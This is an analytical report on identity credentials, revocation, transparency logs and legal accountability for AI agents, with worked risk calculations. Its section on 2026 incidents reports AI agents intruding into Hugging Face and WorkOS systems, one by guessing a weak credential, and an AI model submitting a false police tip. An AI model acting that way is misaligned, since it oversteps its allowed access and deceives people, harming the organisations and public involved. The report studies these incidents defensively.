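The age of the domain check matters when a domain is sold. Suppose the supplier proves that it controls its domain, then sells the domain the same day. Under the old rules, a CA could reuse that check 398 days later to issue a certificate valid for another 398 days, so the supplier could impersonate the new owner for up to 796 days. Under the 2029 rules, the maximum is 10 + 47 = 57 days.

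Let's Encrypt is moving faster. Its certificates now last 90 days by default, and it promises a maximum of 45 days by February 2028 (*Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). By 2028 it will also cut the time it can reuse a domain check from 30 days to seven hours, according to its parent organisation, ISRG. Since January 2026 it has offered all subscribers certificates that last 160 hours, but it has no plan to make these the default, because not everyone has automated renewal (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*).

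These limits don't apply to ANS identity certificates, which come from a private CA. In Courtney and colleagues' example, a registration lasts seven months.

Credentials for agents can be much shorter-lived. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) says that tokens checked offline are extremely hard or even impossible to revoke, and suggests making them last about five minutes. A company with 1,000 agents would need 288,000 renewals a day. If the issuer went down, relying parties could still check existing tokens, but every agent would be locked out within five minutes, much as hard-fail checking locks agents out when the revocation service is down.

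Renewal should also create a new key. Certificates are public, so if the supplier renews with the same key, a thief who has copied that key can use the new certificate too.

### Working out the exposure

The time during which relying parties may accept a bad credential is

exposure = *D* + *P* + min(*R*, *L*)

where *D* is the time until somebody detects the problem, *P* is the time until the issuer publishes the revocation, *R* is the interval at which relying parties refresh their status information, and *L* is how much of the credential's life remains when the issuer publishes. If the credential expires before then, the exposure ends at expiry.

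Courtney and colleagues set a target of 24 hours for ANS monitors to detect a changed DNS record and five minutes for the private CA to publish a revocation. Suppose an attacker takes over the supplier's DNS records and directs customers to a false invoicing agent, which a payment agent pays once a minute. The payment agent checks the false agent's status before every payment, so *R* is zero. The exposure lasts 1,440 + 5 = 1,445 minutes, long enough for 1,445 payments.

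This table uses the same targets for other kinds of credentials and checks.

| Credential | Status check | Longest exposure | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | None | 214 days | 308,160 |
| Seven months | List refreshed every 12 hours | 36 hours 5 minutes | 2,165 |
| Seven months | Before every payment | 24 hours 5 minutes | 1,445 |
| One hour, renewed until the issuer learns of the problem | None | 25 hours 5 minutes | 1,505 |
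| One hour, not renewed | None | 1 hour | 60 |

A one-hour credential limits the damage to 60 payments only if something prevents its renewal. The attacker in this example controls the supplier's DNS and would pass the registrar's domain check at each renewal. Short lifetimes work better against a thief who has copied only the key, or a former owner of the domain, because neither could pass that check.

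If the payment agent checks before every payment, detection time (*D*) accounts for nearly all the exposure. When the finance manager withdraws a permission, *D* is zero, and the payment agent could make at most five more payments under the same publication target. When a supplier secretly changes its model, *D* may be months. The ANS figures are targets rather than measurements, and they leave out the time the registrar needs to confirm a monitor's report.

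Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay in revoking a credential would let a fast agent make about 6,000 unauthorised calls. The OpenID Foundation's white paper suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A token good for ten payments allows no more than ten, however slow the revocation. But somebody has to keep a single count across all banks, or ten banks could each accept ten payments.

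A relying party can also choose how fresh its information must be. *Provable Authority* (2026) accepts a stored status only if

age of status ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the authority's policy)

and can require a live check for the riskiest transactions. It sets separate limits for the evidence behind a credential, because an up-to-date status doesn't make that evidence current. For example, a payment agent could confirm a minute ago that nobody had revoked the invoicing agent's credential, although the audit behind it was a year old.

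### What happens to sub-agents

Suppose the payment agent has passed part of its authority to a transfer agent, and the finance manager then revokes the payment agent's permission. The transfer agent may hold a token that banks can check offline. The OpenID Foundation's white paper calls this problem "largely unsolved" because there is no clear way to pass the revocation immediately down a chain of such tokens.

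The bank could check the status of every token in the chain, but each link adds delay. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) instead proposes making each sub-agent's credential depend on regular signed proofs that its parent is still active. If the payment agent had to issue a proof every minute and banks rejected any proof older than two minutes, the transfer agent would lose its authority within two minutes of the last proof. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) notes that this time limit depends on assumptions about timing and keys. If the payment agent crashed, its sub-agents would also stop, even if nobody had revoked any credentials.

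A sub-agent may also have more than one parent. Suppose the company's payment agent and refund agent both authorise the transfer agent to send money to suppliers, and the transfer agent passes some of the work to a currency agent at another company. If the payment agent withdraws its authorisation, the transfer agent should keep working for the refund agent. Revoking everything below the payment agent would wrongly stop both the transfer agent and the currency agent.

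If there were no refund agent, both should lose their authority. But a revocation that spread only through the first company's systems would not reach the currency agent.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule that handles both cases. Let *G* be the network of authorisations and reach(*G*) the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by at least one valid path. If somebody withdraws authorisation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

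reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without", so these are the agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none after it. The calculation has to treat each permission separately, or the transfer agent could keep a permission that only the payment agent had given it.

The researchers recorded 500 runs of agent workflows and replayed withdrawals of authorisations. In 320 cases where an agent had another valid parent, the rule kept the agent active, while revoking everything below the withdrawn authorisation stopped the agent every time. In all 880 cases where agents in another organisation should have lost authority, a revocation limited to one organisation missed some of those agents. These results follow from the rule's definition, and the researchers designed the workflows, so the counts don't show how common such cases are in practice.

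Software also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the payment agent and the refund agent both withdraw, a program that checks each withdrawal separately finds another parent each time and revokes nothing. In randomly generated networks, checking separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. VERA computes which agents should lose authority but does not send out the result, so a company would still need alerts or short-lived tokens.

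### Revocation under each vouching model

| Vouching model | Who can revoke | How relying parties find out | Effect on sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority | The authority | They look up its list or query a credential's status | The authority must remove each one, unless it manages them as a group |
| Registrar (ANS) | The registrar, on its own findings or at the operator's request | They check the private CA's status information or the log | None, because the register doesn't link them to a parent |
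| Federation | The operator, or the anchor for a whole company | A partner tells them, or the anchor's statement expires | They fail if the company loses recognition, but not if only the parent agent does |
| Web of trust | Each endorser, for its own endorsement | They fetch the latest endorsements | They fail if every path to them runs through the parent |

A public log can't revoke anything by itself, but it can show relying parties and monitors that a registrar has done so.

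A central authority that keeps a list can publish a withdrawal fastest. In a network of registrars, the withdrawal may have to pass through more systems. In *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for such a network, a change of status may pass through a blockchain, a central platform, an index and each node's stored copies. *OpenAgenet* therefore calls for every check to report where the status came from and how old it is.

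In a federation, the operator is well placed to notice a stolen key, and it knows at once when it retires an agent. But an operator that swapped its model to cheat customers has no reason to revoke its own credential. Its partners would have to discover the swap themselves, and could then block the agent only on their own systems. Nguyen and Husain's simulation didn't measure the delay before revocation, because it began with the partner already revoked.

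Permissions are hard to place in the table because the principal should control them under every model. If the finance manager withdraws the payment agent's permission to pay, the bank should honor the withdrawal even though the registrar still considers the agent genuine.

### Revoking the wrong agent

Fast revocation also makes mistakes more damaging. If a registrar wrongly revokes the supplier's invoicing agent, customers stop paying genuine invoices. ANS guards against false reports by requiring several monitors to agree before a registrar acts. Monitors must also distinguish an agent whose records have changed from one they can't reach, so that they don't mistake a network failure for an attack.

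Even then, the registrar starts with a reversible suppression, which removes the agent from directories. That protects customers looking for a new supplier, but the certificate still verifies, and a payment agent that already has the invoicing agent's address won't notice the suppression unless it checks the log.

*OpenAgenet* also separates suspension from revocation. Only an authorised party should change a credential's status, and each change should record the old and new status, the reason and the time. Restoring a suspended credential is a different operation from issuing a new one, and whether a revoked agent can get a new credential depends on the network's rules.

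A reversible step makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is bad, *H* the harm if a bad agent stays active and *C* the cost of stopping an honest one. Acting is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If the possible harm is $50,000 and a short suspension would cost an honest supplier $1,000, the registrar should suspend the agent once *p* exceeds about 2%. If permanent revocation would cost the supplier $20,000, the registrar should revoke only once *p* exceeds about 29%.

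ANS has weaker safeguards when a domain appears to change hands. If a different operator registers a version of an agent at the same domain, Courtney and colleagues require the registrar to revoke the earlier registration. This works well for a sale, but an attacker who briefly took over the supplier's DNS could pass the domain check, register a false agent and cause the registrar to revoke the genuine one permanently. After recovering its domain, the supplier would have to register again under a new version number. It would be safer for the registrar to suppress the earlier registration while it contacted the previous operator.

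An issuer of short-lived credentials can wrongfully cut off an agent by declining to renew its credential. This is less visible than revoking it, because the issuer doesn't have to publish a revocation or give a reason. To protect operators, the issuer's rules would have to treat a refusal to renew like a revocation, with a recorded reason and a way to appeal.

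## What happens when vouching bodies are breached or collude

An appeal protects an honest operator whose agent has been wrongly cut off, but not a customer who relies on a credential that should never have been issued. In the $50,000 case, an intruder could break into one vouching body and sign a false credential for the supplier's invoicing agent, as an intruder at DigiNotar did with a certificate for Google. Several bodies could also collude to deceive the payment agent. Even without a breach or collusion, registrars might compete for paying applicants by checking less, and the impostor could apply to the one that checks least.

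Requiring signatures from several bodies is a good defence against a breach of any one of them. It is weaker against collusion, and it hardly helps if all the bodies have skipped the same check, because they will all sign.

Agents can collude with one another too. Two suppliers' pricing agents might agree to raise prices even though all their credentials are accurate. Better vouching would show customers whom the agents work for but would not stop the agreement. A vouching body can do more about a Sybil attack, in which one person's agents pose as independent parties, because it can refuse to certify them as separate.

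### Any one of five, or three of five

Suppose there are five vouching bodies, and each has an independent probability *p* of being corrupt in a given year, meaning that an intruder or a dishonest insider can make it sign anything. If the payment agent accepts a credential from any one of them, its risk of being exposed to a corrupt body that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for browsers' certificate authorities. For *n* = 5 and *p* = 0.05, the risk is about 23%.

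The payment agent could instead require at least three of the five to sign the same claim. The chance that three or more are corrupt is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

or about 0.12%, nearly 200 times lower. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three bodies from five, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four.

Now add a 1% chance of a single event that corrupts all five at once, such as a flaw in software they all use. The risk becomes

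0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%

| Signatures required | Risk if bodies fail independently | Risk with a 1% shared cause | Refusals that block an honest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 23.4% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 1 |

The shared cause makes little difference when one signature is enough, but it accounts for about 90% of the risk when the payment agent requires three. Requiring a fourth or fifth signature then barely reduces the risk, and it makes it easier for a hostile or broken body to block an honest supplier. Requiring five signatures out of nine bodies wouldn't help either, because the risk would still be 1.0% if the shared cause affected all nine.

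These probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured *p* for registrars of agents. Mozilla (2025) counted roughly 160 compliance incidents at certificate authorities in a year, but these include late reports as well as faulty certificates, so the count can't be converted into a rate of corruption.

PGP's rule that a key needs three marginally trusted signatures is a threshold of this kind. An ANS client relies on one registrar. Under a federation's own-organisation rule, the payment agent relies only on the supplier's CA, so the risk is 5% instead of 23%. A threshold would be hard to add there, because no other member knows the supplier's agents as well as the supplier does.

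### Why separate bodies fail together

Two registrars with different names may have the same owner, who can give both the same order. They may also run the same software. In 2024 the certificate authority Entrust traced an error in its revocation lists to a function in a programming library, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues*. The error was minor, but any other authority using the same function in the same way would have made it too.

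A breach at one cloud company could expose every registrar that rents servers from it. If the registrars are all in one country, a court or security service could order all of them to sign something, or to keep quiet about it.

Separate registrars may depend on the same evidence. If five registrars each confirm control of a domain by looking up its DNS records, an attacker who takes over those records can fool all five, even though they have different owners, software and hosts. A registrar that phoned the supplier's finance office on a known number would add more protection than four more that checked DNS.

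A relying party can't see most of these connections from a credential, so it has to ask who owns each body, where the body runs and what it checks, and ask again when the answers might have changed.

### One log with two histories

A transparency log can expose a corrupt registrar, but the log's operator may also be corrupt. A consistency proof doesn't show that two people received the same tree heads.

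A dishonest operator can therefore keep two trees. It shows the payment agent a tree with a false entry for the invoicing agent, and shows the supplier's monitor a tree without that entry. Both trees pass every check, and the supplier never learns about the false agent.

transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains how witnesses address this. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the log presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and co-signs only if the new tree extends the old one. An honest witness that has co-signed one of the two trees will therefore refuse the other. The specification *tlog cosignature* has clients check for a quorum, a minimum number of co-signatures, before they trust a proof that an entry is in the log.

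The quorum has to be large enough. Suppose clients require *k* of *n* witnesses, and *f* of the witnesses are dishonest and will sign both trees. The operator needs 2*k* signatures to get both trees accepted. The honest witnesses supply at most *n* − *f* between them and the dishonest ones 2*f*, so the operator must fail if

2*k* > *n* + *f*

If a log's tree needs signatures from three of five witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough to let two conflicting trees through. Two honest witnesses can sign the first tree, the other two can sign the second, and the dishonest one can sign both, giving each tree three signatures. A quorum of four would withstand two dishonest witnesses.

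Monitors can make a smaller quorum safer. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) advises them to compare the tree heads held by every co-signer that relying parties accept. If at least one honest witness signed the tree that the payment agent saw, the supplier's monitor will find that tree. This works whenever *k* > *f*, so with this check a three-of-five quorum withstands two dishonest witnesses. If each witness has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance of an undetected split falls from as much as 23% to 0.12%. But the monitor finds the split only after it has happened, and the payment agent may already have sent the money.

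The client and the monitor must also have witnesses in common, or the operator could show one tree to the client's witnesses and another to the monitor's. Ready-made witness lists can help. Sigsum, an open-source log system, added named trust policies in February (Rudberg, 2026, *Named policies for Sigsum*).

Witnesses don't examine the entries, so they would co-sign a log that contained a false registration. A log's operator could also include an entry in the tree and withhold it from everyone. If the log's co-signers are only witnesses, monitors can still see that an entry is missing, and relying parties can reject it by its number without knowing its contents. Benjamin and colleagues describe a stronger kind of co-signer, a mirror, which keeps and publishes a full copy of the log. Mirrors are more expensive to run and may delay new certificates.

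Witness networks have so far been small. transparency.dev reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small dedicated machines kept by trusted custodians in different places. One team at Google, TrustFabric, operates the network and is its only "reputational unit", so a relying party that counted 15 independent witnesses would badly overestimate its protection. The custodians do make the team harder to coerce. According to transparency.dev, the team was also preparing production versions of a separate set of witnesses that run in Google's cloud.

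### Browsers require separate operators

Chrome typically requires a certificate valid for up to 180 days to have signed promises from two logs, and one valid for longer to have three, according to Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome used to require that one log be Google's, which made Google's logs a single point of failure. It dropped that requirement in April 2022, according to Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy*.

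Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* requires new log operators to assert that they are organisationally independent of all existing ones and to tell Google if that changes. Google monitors the logs, including whether they look consistent from every point of view, and can remove one at any time for any reason. However, operators report their own independence, and two independent organisations can still share software, a cloud provider or a government.

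Requiring promises from two log operators makes collusion harder but not impossible. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency SCT Auditing* points out that a browser sees only the logs' promises to publish a certificate, so a CA and two log operators could in theory get it to accept one that was never published. The CA chooses which logs to use, so an attacker who controls a CA needs any two corrupt operators on Chrome's list. If each operator independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 2.3% with five operators and 8.6% with ten. Adding operators helps the system keep running when some fail, but it also gives an attacker more candidates if the number required stays at two.

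Benjamin and colleagues' newer design makes outside co-signers even more important, because each CA runs its own log. They advise relying parties to require signatures from the CA and a quorum of other co-signers. According to Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), Chrome was testing the design with Cloudflare and planned to introduce the first public certificates in early 2027 with organisations that already run trusted logs.

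### When an ANS registrar also runs the log

ANS has reasonable defences against a breach of one registrar. Each log entry records which part of the registrar's system handled it, so auditors can find everything an intruder touched. Courtney and colleagues also do not let the registrar write the DNS record that holds the server certificate's fingerprint. An intruder there could therefore register a false agent but could not make it pass the Silver check at the supplier's domain.

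The system's designers acknowledge that its guarantees fail if the registrar and the log operator collude. When one company holds both roles, as GoDaddy does today, it could break those guarantees without anyone else's cooperation. An intruder or dishonest insider with access to both systems could forge a registration and hide it from the supplier.

The main proposed remedy is to publish the log's top hash regularly on a public ledger that neither the registrar nor the log's operator controls. If the operator later rewrote an old entry, the log would no longer match the published hash. The ledger could also expose an operator who showed different histories to different people, because the false history's top hash would not match the published one.

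But as it stands, the remedy protects the log's past better than it protects a client making a payment, because the client's checks don't include that comparison. In the most thorough procedure that Courtney and colleagues describe, the client verifies the DNS record, the registrar's signature, the proof of inclusion, the signature on the tree head and the agent's latest status. A colluding registrar and log could produce a false tree that passed all five checks if an attacker also controlled the DNS record or the false agent had its own domain. Meanwhile, the supplier's monitor would compare the other tree with the ledger and find that everything matched.

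The second remedy is federation, in which one company registers an agent and another, independent company runs the log. Courtney and colleagues leave a network of several registrars to future work. The passage they cite for federation only lists places where ANS could run, such as inside one company or among partners. They also say that an agent can use separate companies but don't require it to, so a dishonest registrar would choose its own log.

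A client could close most of this gap by copying the web's rules. It would accept a registration only if different companies ran the registrar and the log, and a quorum of outside witnesses had co-signed the tree head. ANS already has the tree heads and consistency proofs that witnesses need. Finding enough independent witnesses would be harder than writing the software.

### Certifiers paid by the organisations they check

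Witnesses and thresholds don't help much if registrars have stopped checking applicants carefully. If an impostor applies to five registrars that each independently catch 90% of impostors, the chance that at least one accepts the impostor is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Careful registrars also lose customers to less careful ones.

The best evidence on this comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the existing system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers changed the audit market for some plants to give auditors more reason to be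 accurate. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants were falsely passed as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution.

The experiment is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor can affect what the auditor reports. It applies most directly to auditors who might vouch for how a supplier manages its agents and to registrars that judge company documents, and less to automated domain checks. Its success may be harder to repeat with agents, because a second inspector can measure a chimney again but can't easily establish which model an agent was running last month. Relying parties could still pay into a common fund that assigns auditors to suppliers, so auditors wouldn't lose work by reporting problems.

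Entrust, a certificate authority, faced similar pressure. In March 2024 it learned that about 26,668 of its Extended Validation certificates lacked a required link to its policies. Industry rules gave it five days to revoke them. According to Mozilla, Entrust at first kept issuing such certificates and declined to revoke the old ones. It argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link had no effect on security and that revocation would hurt customers, and it proposed changing the rule. After strong criticism it agreed to revoke the certificates, but had revoked only 55% by 1 May.

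Customers had resisted revocation before. In an earlier case, Entrust listed eight that objected to replacing faulty certificates immediately, some because they froze system changes at the end of the year. Revoking on time would have inconvenienced an authority's paying customers for the benefit of visitors to their websites, who paid the authority nothing.

Entrust had a reasonable argument about the missing link, since it didn't let anyone impersonate a website. The case is therefore evidence that an authority put its customers' convenience before the rules, not that it certified impostors. Mozilla asked for a concrete plan in May and reminded Entrust that it had promised faster action in 2020. In June, Google's Chrome Security Team announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments.

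For its new certificate system, Google is considering continuous public monitoring that could replace annual third-party audits. Prospective CAs could first prove their reliability by running mirrors and checking other CAs' work. Google is also exploring domain checks that leave public evidence, so anyone can verify them later. A registrar of agents could publish the same kind of evidence, which would expose skipped domain checks but not a careless reading of a company's documents.

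### Who could remove a registrar of agents

The planned governing body for ANS registrars would resemble the CA/Browser Forum, but browser makers removed Entrust, not the forum. DigiCert, a rival certificate authority, says the forum doesn't decide which authorities to trust. Each maker of browsers or other software decides for itself. According to DigiCert, Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates after 11 November 2024, Apple after 15 November and Mozilla after 30 November.

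Browser makers don't always agree on which certificate authorities to trust. In May 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting two of them by default, Netlock and the Taiwanese company Chunghwa Telecom. Chunghwa said it had been late in adapting some procedures to Chrome's new requirements. Focus Taiwan reported that users of Safari and Edge were unaffected. A registrar of agents might likewise keep operating if only some relying parties rejected it.

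The planned federation registry would be ANS's closest equivalent to a browser's list. Whoever controlled the registry could remove a registrar from every client that relied on the registry. Until the registry exists, the ANS developer kit installs the first registrar's root. A client that wanted to drop this registrar would have to remove that root on its own, and would then have no other registrar to use.

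Companies that check agents for many websites or merchants, such as Cloudflare and the card networks, would also have enough influence that a registrar would lose much of its value to operators if they refused its agents. But these companies keep their own lists of approved agents, so they might gain from removing a competitor. To show that they had treated the registrar fairly, they would need to publish their reasons and keep a public record of incidents, like the one Mozilla kept for Entrust.

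Removing a vouching body need not cut off all its customers at once. Chrome kept trusting existing Entrust certificates and used the logs' timestamps to identify new ones, so Entrust couldn't avoid the deadline by backdating certificates. Website owners had more than four months' notice and could switch when their certificates expired. An ANS client could apply a similar cut-off to a registrar's log entries. The public ledger could show whether an entry existed before the deadline, even if the registrar ran the log.

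A future deadline suits a lax registrar but not a breached one, because the breached registrar's earlier registrations may include false agents. Relying parties would have to suspend all of that registrar's agents until someone rechecked them, much as the Dutch government had to replace its DigiNotar certificates. The suspension would be much less disruptive if a second registrar were already running and ready to accept the agents.

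## Whether vouching makes anyone answerable for what an agent does

Dropping a careless registrar protects future customers but does not repay a company that has already lost $50,000. To recover the money, the company first has to find out whose agent caused the loss. In three incidents in 2026, the agent's owner provided that information.

### How the owners became known

After the stray agent took WorkOS's sales records in October, the company could identify the kind of software but not who was running it. WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, reported an AI-assisted attack framework and linked to security companies' research on hostile groups that used one. The researcher, who had been running benchmark tests, contacted the company between 3 and 5 November. According to the *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the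 researcher supplied request details, times and traces the agent had left, and WorkOS and an outside forensics firm matched these to the company's logs. The agent had first reached the tool on 25 October, at least nine days before WorkOS knew whose agent it was.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had a similar problem in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed an intrusion to an autonomous agent system on 16 July. The company did not yet know which language model the agent used, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had not known this either until a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

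Also in July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026). Searching for such actions can take a lot of work. In a separate review of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic went through more than 141,000 items (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026).

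### What a credential would have changed

WorkOS would have known whom to call on 25 October if the agent had presented a credential naming the researcher and the tool had recorded it. The tool required a credential, but it accepted a weak one meant for software development, which the agent could guess. That credential let the agent in without revealing anything about the agent's owner.

If the intruding agent had signed its requests, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI before OpenAI discovered the breach itself. But nothing obliged the agent to sign them. An operator can add signatures where traffic leaves its network, so that an agent can't omit them. This works only while the agent's traffic takes that route, and an agent outside its operator's control may use another.

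Turning away agents without credentials makes sense for a private sales tool, but a police tip line may need to accept anonymous tips from people, and software can pose as a person. A signature would have let the police call Anthropic in July, but only if Anthropic's software had attached one voluntarily.

Voluntary credentials are therefore most useful for accidents whose operators are willing to be found. All three owners eventually identified themselves, so they might have used credentials if that had been easy. A criminal would omit the credential or use a stolen one.

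### From a name to a penalty

Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent that does anything consequential. But besides the agent's name, the injured party needs a signed record of what the agent did, a link to a person or company that the law recognises, and somebody able to impose a penalty.

A verified Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) can link an agent to a legal entity, which a domain name or a public key cannot do by itself. A court, a regulator or a business partner may then impose consequences on that entity. By late August, the Alabama attorney general's office had sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face incident, and other states' attorneys general had made requests of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even a subpoena, which demands evidence rather than imposing a penalty,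 needs a known recipient, and on 16 July nobody at Hugging Face could have told an attorney general who that was.

The possibility of a penalty deters a fraudster who cares only about money if

*qe* min(*F*, *W*) > *G*

where *q* is the probability that somebody traces the agent to its owner, *e* is the probability that a penalty follows, *F* is its size, *W* is what the owner can pay and *G* is the gain from the fraud. Suppose *q* is 90%, *e* is 10% and the fraudster can afford a $200,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $18,000, well below the $50,000 gain. Perfect tracing would raise it only to $20,000, whereas raising *e* to 50% would bring it to $90,000. If the fraudster could hide behind a company with assets of $5,000, the expected penalty could never exceed $5,000.

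These figures are illustrative, but they show why better identification may achieve little where enforcement is weak. A vouching body could also help with *W*, for example by requiring a deposit or insurance before it accepts an operator.

| Vouching model | Whom the credential leads to | Who can impose a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Central authority | The operator that applied | The authority, by withdrawing approval everywhere, and a card network also by reversing payments |
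| Registrar | The domain's holder, or a company if the registrar verified its LEI | The registrar, by revoking the registration, and a court |
| Federation | A member organisation | Partners, under their contracts, and the anchor, by expelling the member |
| Web of trust | A key and the peers who endorsed it | Peers, by withdrawing their endorsements |

Regular partners in a federation can most easily hold each other answerable, because each already knows the other's legal identity and has a contract to enforce. A public log can preserve evidence under all four models, but it can't penalise anyone.

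### Records of what an agent did

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. All three agents may have valid credentials. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of them departed from the request.

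Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record, which would apply to the $50,000 case as follows.

| Record | What it captures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and refusals | The finance manager approves the invoice |
| Authorisation transition | Each change in permissions | The approval adds permission to pay the supplier |
| Delegation | Who passed what authority to whom | The payment agent lets a transfer agent pay one invoice within the hour |
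| Action | What happened where the action took effect | The bank sends $50,000 to a particular account |

All records from the same task share a number, and each can point to the event that led to it. An auditor can start with the bank's transfer and work back to the manager's approval.

The auditor can also replay the changes in permissions in order. If *A*(*t*) is the set of actions permitted after all changes up to time *t*, an action *a* at that time was authorised only if

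*a* ∈ *A*(*t*)

Suppose the manager withdrew permission at 10:02 and the bank paid at 10:04. The payment was unauthorised, but the parties could still dispute whether anyone had told the bank by then. A delegation token alone would not settle this, because it shows only what the manager allowed when the login service issued the token.

An operator could alter the records it keeps about its own agent, so Kühlewind and Birkholz want a separate service to sign and store them. Each service the agent uses would also record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. Important records would go into a SCITT-style transparency log, so nobody could later deny that they existed. Alternatively, two agents could exchange records and each operator could keep its own store, which is simpler but requires more trust in the operators.

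The two researchers acknowledge that their design can't help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if everyone involved colludes. It is also meant to reconstruct events afterwards, not to stop a bad payment. Still, such records might have shortened the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had to find out what their own models had done.

Records can also imply more accountability than the recipient can verify. An IETF draft on binding agents to principals warns that this can happen when a protocol merges several claims into one identity label. The draft asks protocol designers to state, for each claim, which field carries it and who checks it. For example, a record that lists the finance manager as principal doesn't prove that the manager approved anything unless the approval has its own signature.

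Another draft, IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), covers tasks that cross from one company to another and applies the rule that each step may only narrow authority. The goal is to let any relying party check the limit instead of depending on the first company's internal policy.

### The AUDIT session in November

These records would be much more useful if every company used the same format. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF to hold a session on forming a working group, and Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft joined the request. They argued that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of what happens, but that no common method connects a user's intent, the chain of delegation and the resulting action across organisations. The group would define a shared data model and a way to pass the connecting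 information from one service to the next.

The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July, but AUDIT got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda allotted 90 minutes and ruled out presentations of proposed solutions. Three speakers were to describe uses for individuals, for companies setting up cloud services, and for audits of audio and text. The longest item was a half-hour open discussion of the group's scope and charter.

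Sessions of this type help the IETF judge whether a problem is clear enough, and interest strong enough, to justify a working group, but they do not approve standards. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still an individual draft, and its record formats are only illustrations.

### Principal, operator or model provider

Good records can show which agent went wrong, but who pays is a legal question that depends on the country, the contracts and the kind of harm.

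A principal usually can't escape a contract by blaming its software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If the payment agent orders goods that nobody at the company wanted, the company may have to pay for them. With a delegation token, the supplier can show that the order was within the agent's limits, or the company can show that the supplier ignored those limits.

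Operators would also struggle to disclaim responsibility for their agents. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Its rulings don't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply just as well to an agent that takes bookings.

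The model provider is harder to hold liable. It usually has no contract with the injured party, and its contract with the operator may limit what it owes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company that paid a false invoice could not claim under it. A claimant would also have to show that the model was at fault, which is difficult if nobody can establish which model was running.

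OpenAI and Anthropic were each both the provider and the operator in their incidents, so neither could blame a separate party in the other role. In the WorkOS case, the operator was a researcher, who accepted responsibility.

### When the vouching body made the mistake

A vouching body's liability varies widely with where it operates and what it sells. The EU's eIDAS regulation covers trust service providers, whose services include issuing certificates for electronic signatures, company seals and websites. Under Article 13, a provider is liable for damage it causes intentionally or negligently by breaching its duties under the regulation. Normally the injured party has to prove the provider's fault. But if the provider is "qualified", a status that involves stricter supervision, the law presumes fault and the provider has to disprove it. Qualified providers must also have enough money or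 insurance to cover claims.

The presumption matters because outsiders rarely see how a vouching body checked an applicant. DigiNotar's bankruptcy within weeks of its breach becoming public suggests that the insurance matters too. Providers can still limit their liability by restricting how customers may use a certificate, if they announce the restrictions beforehand and third parties can recognise them.

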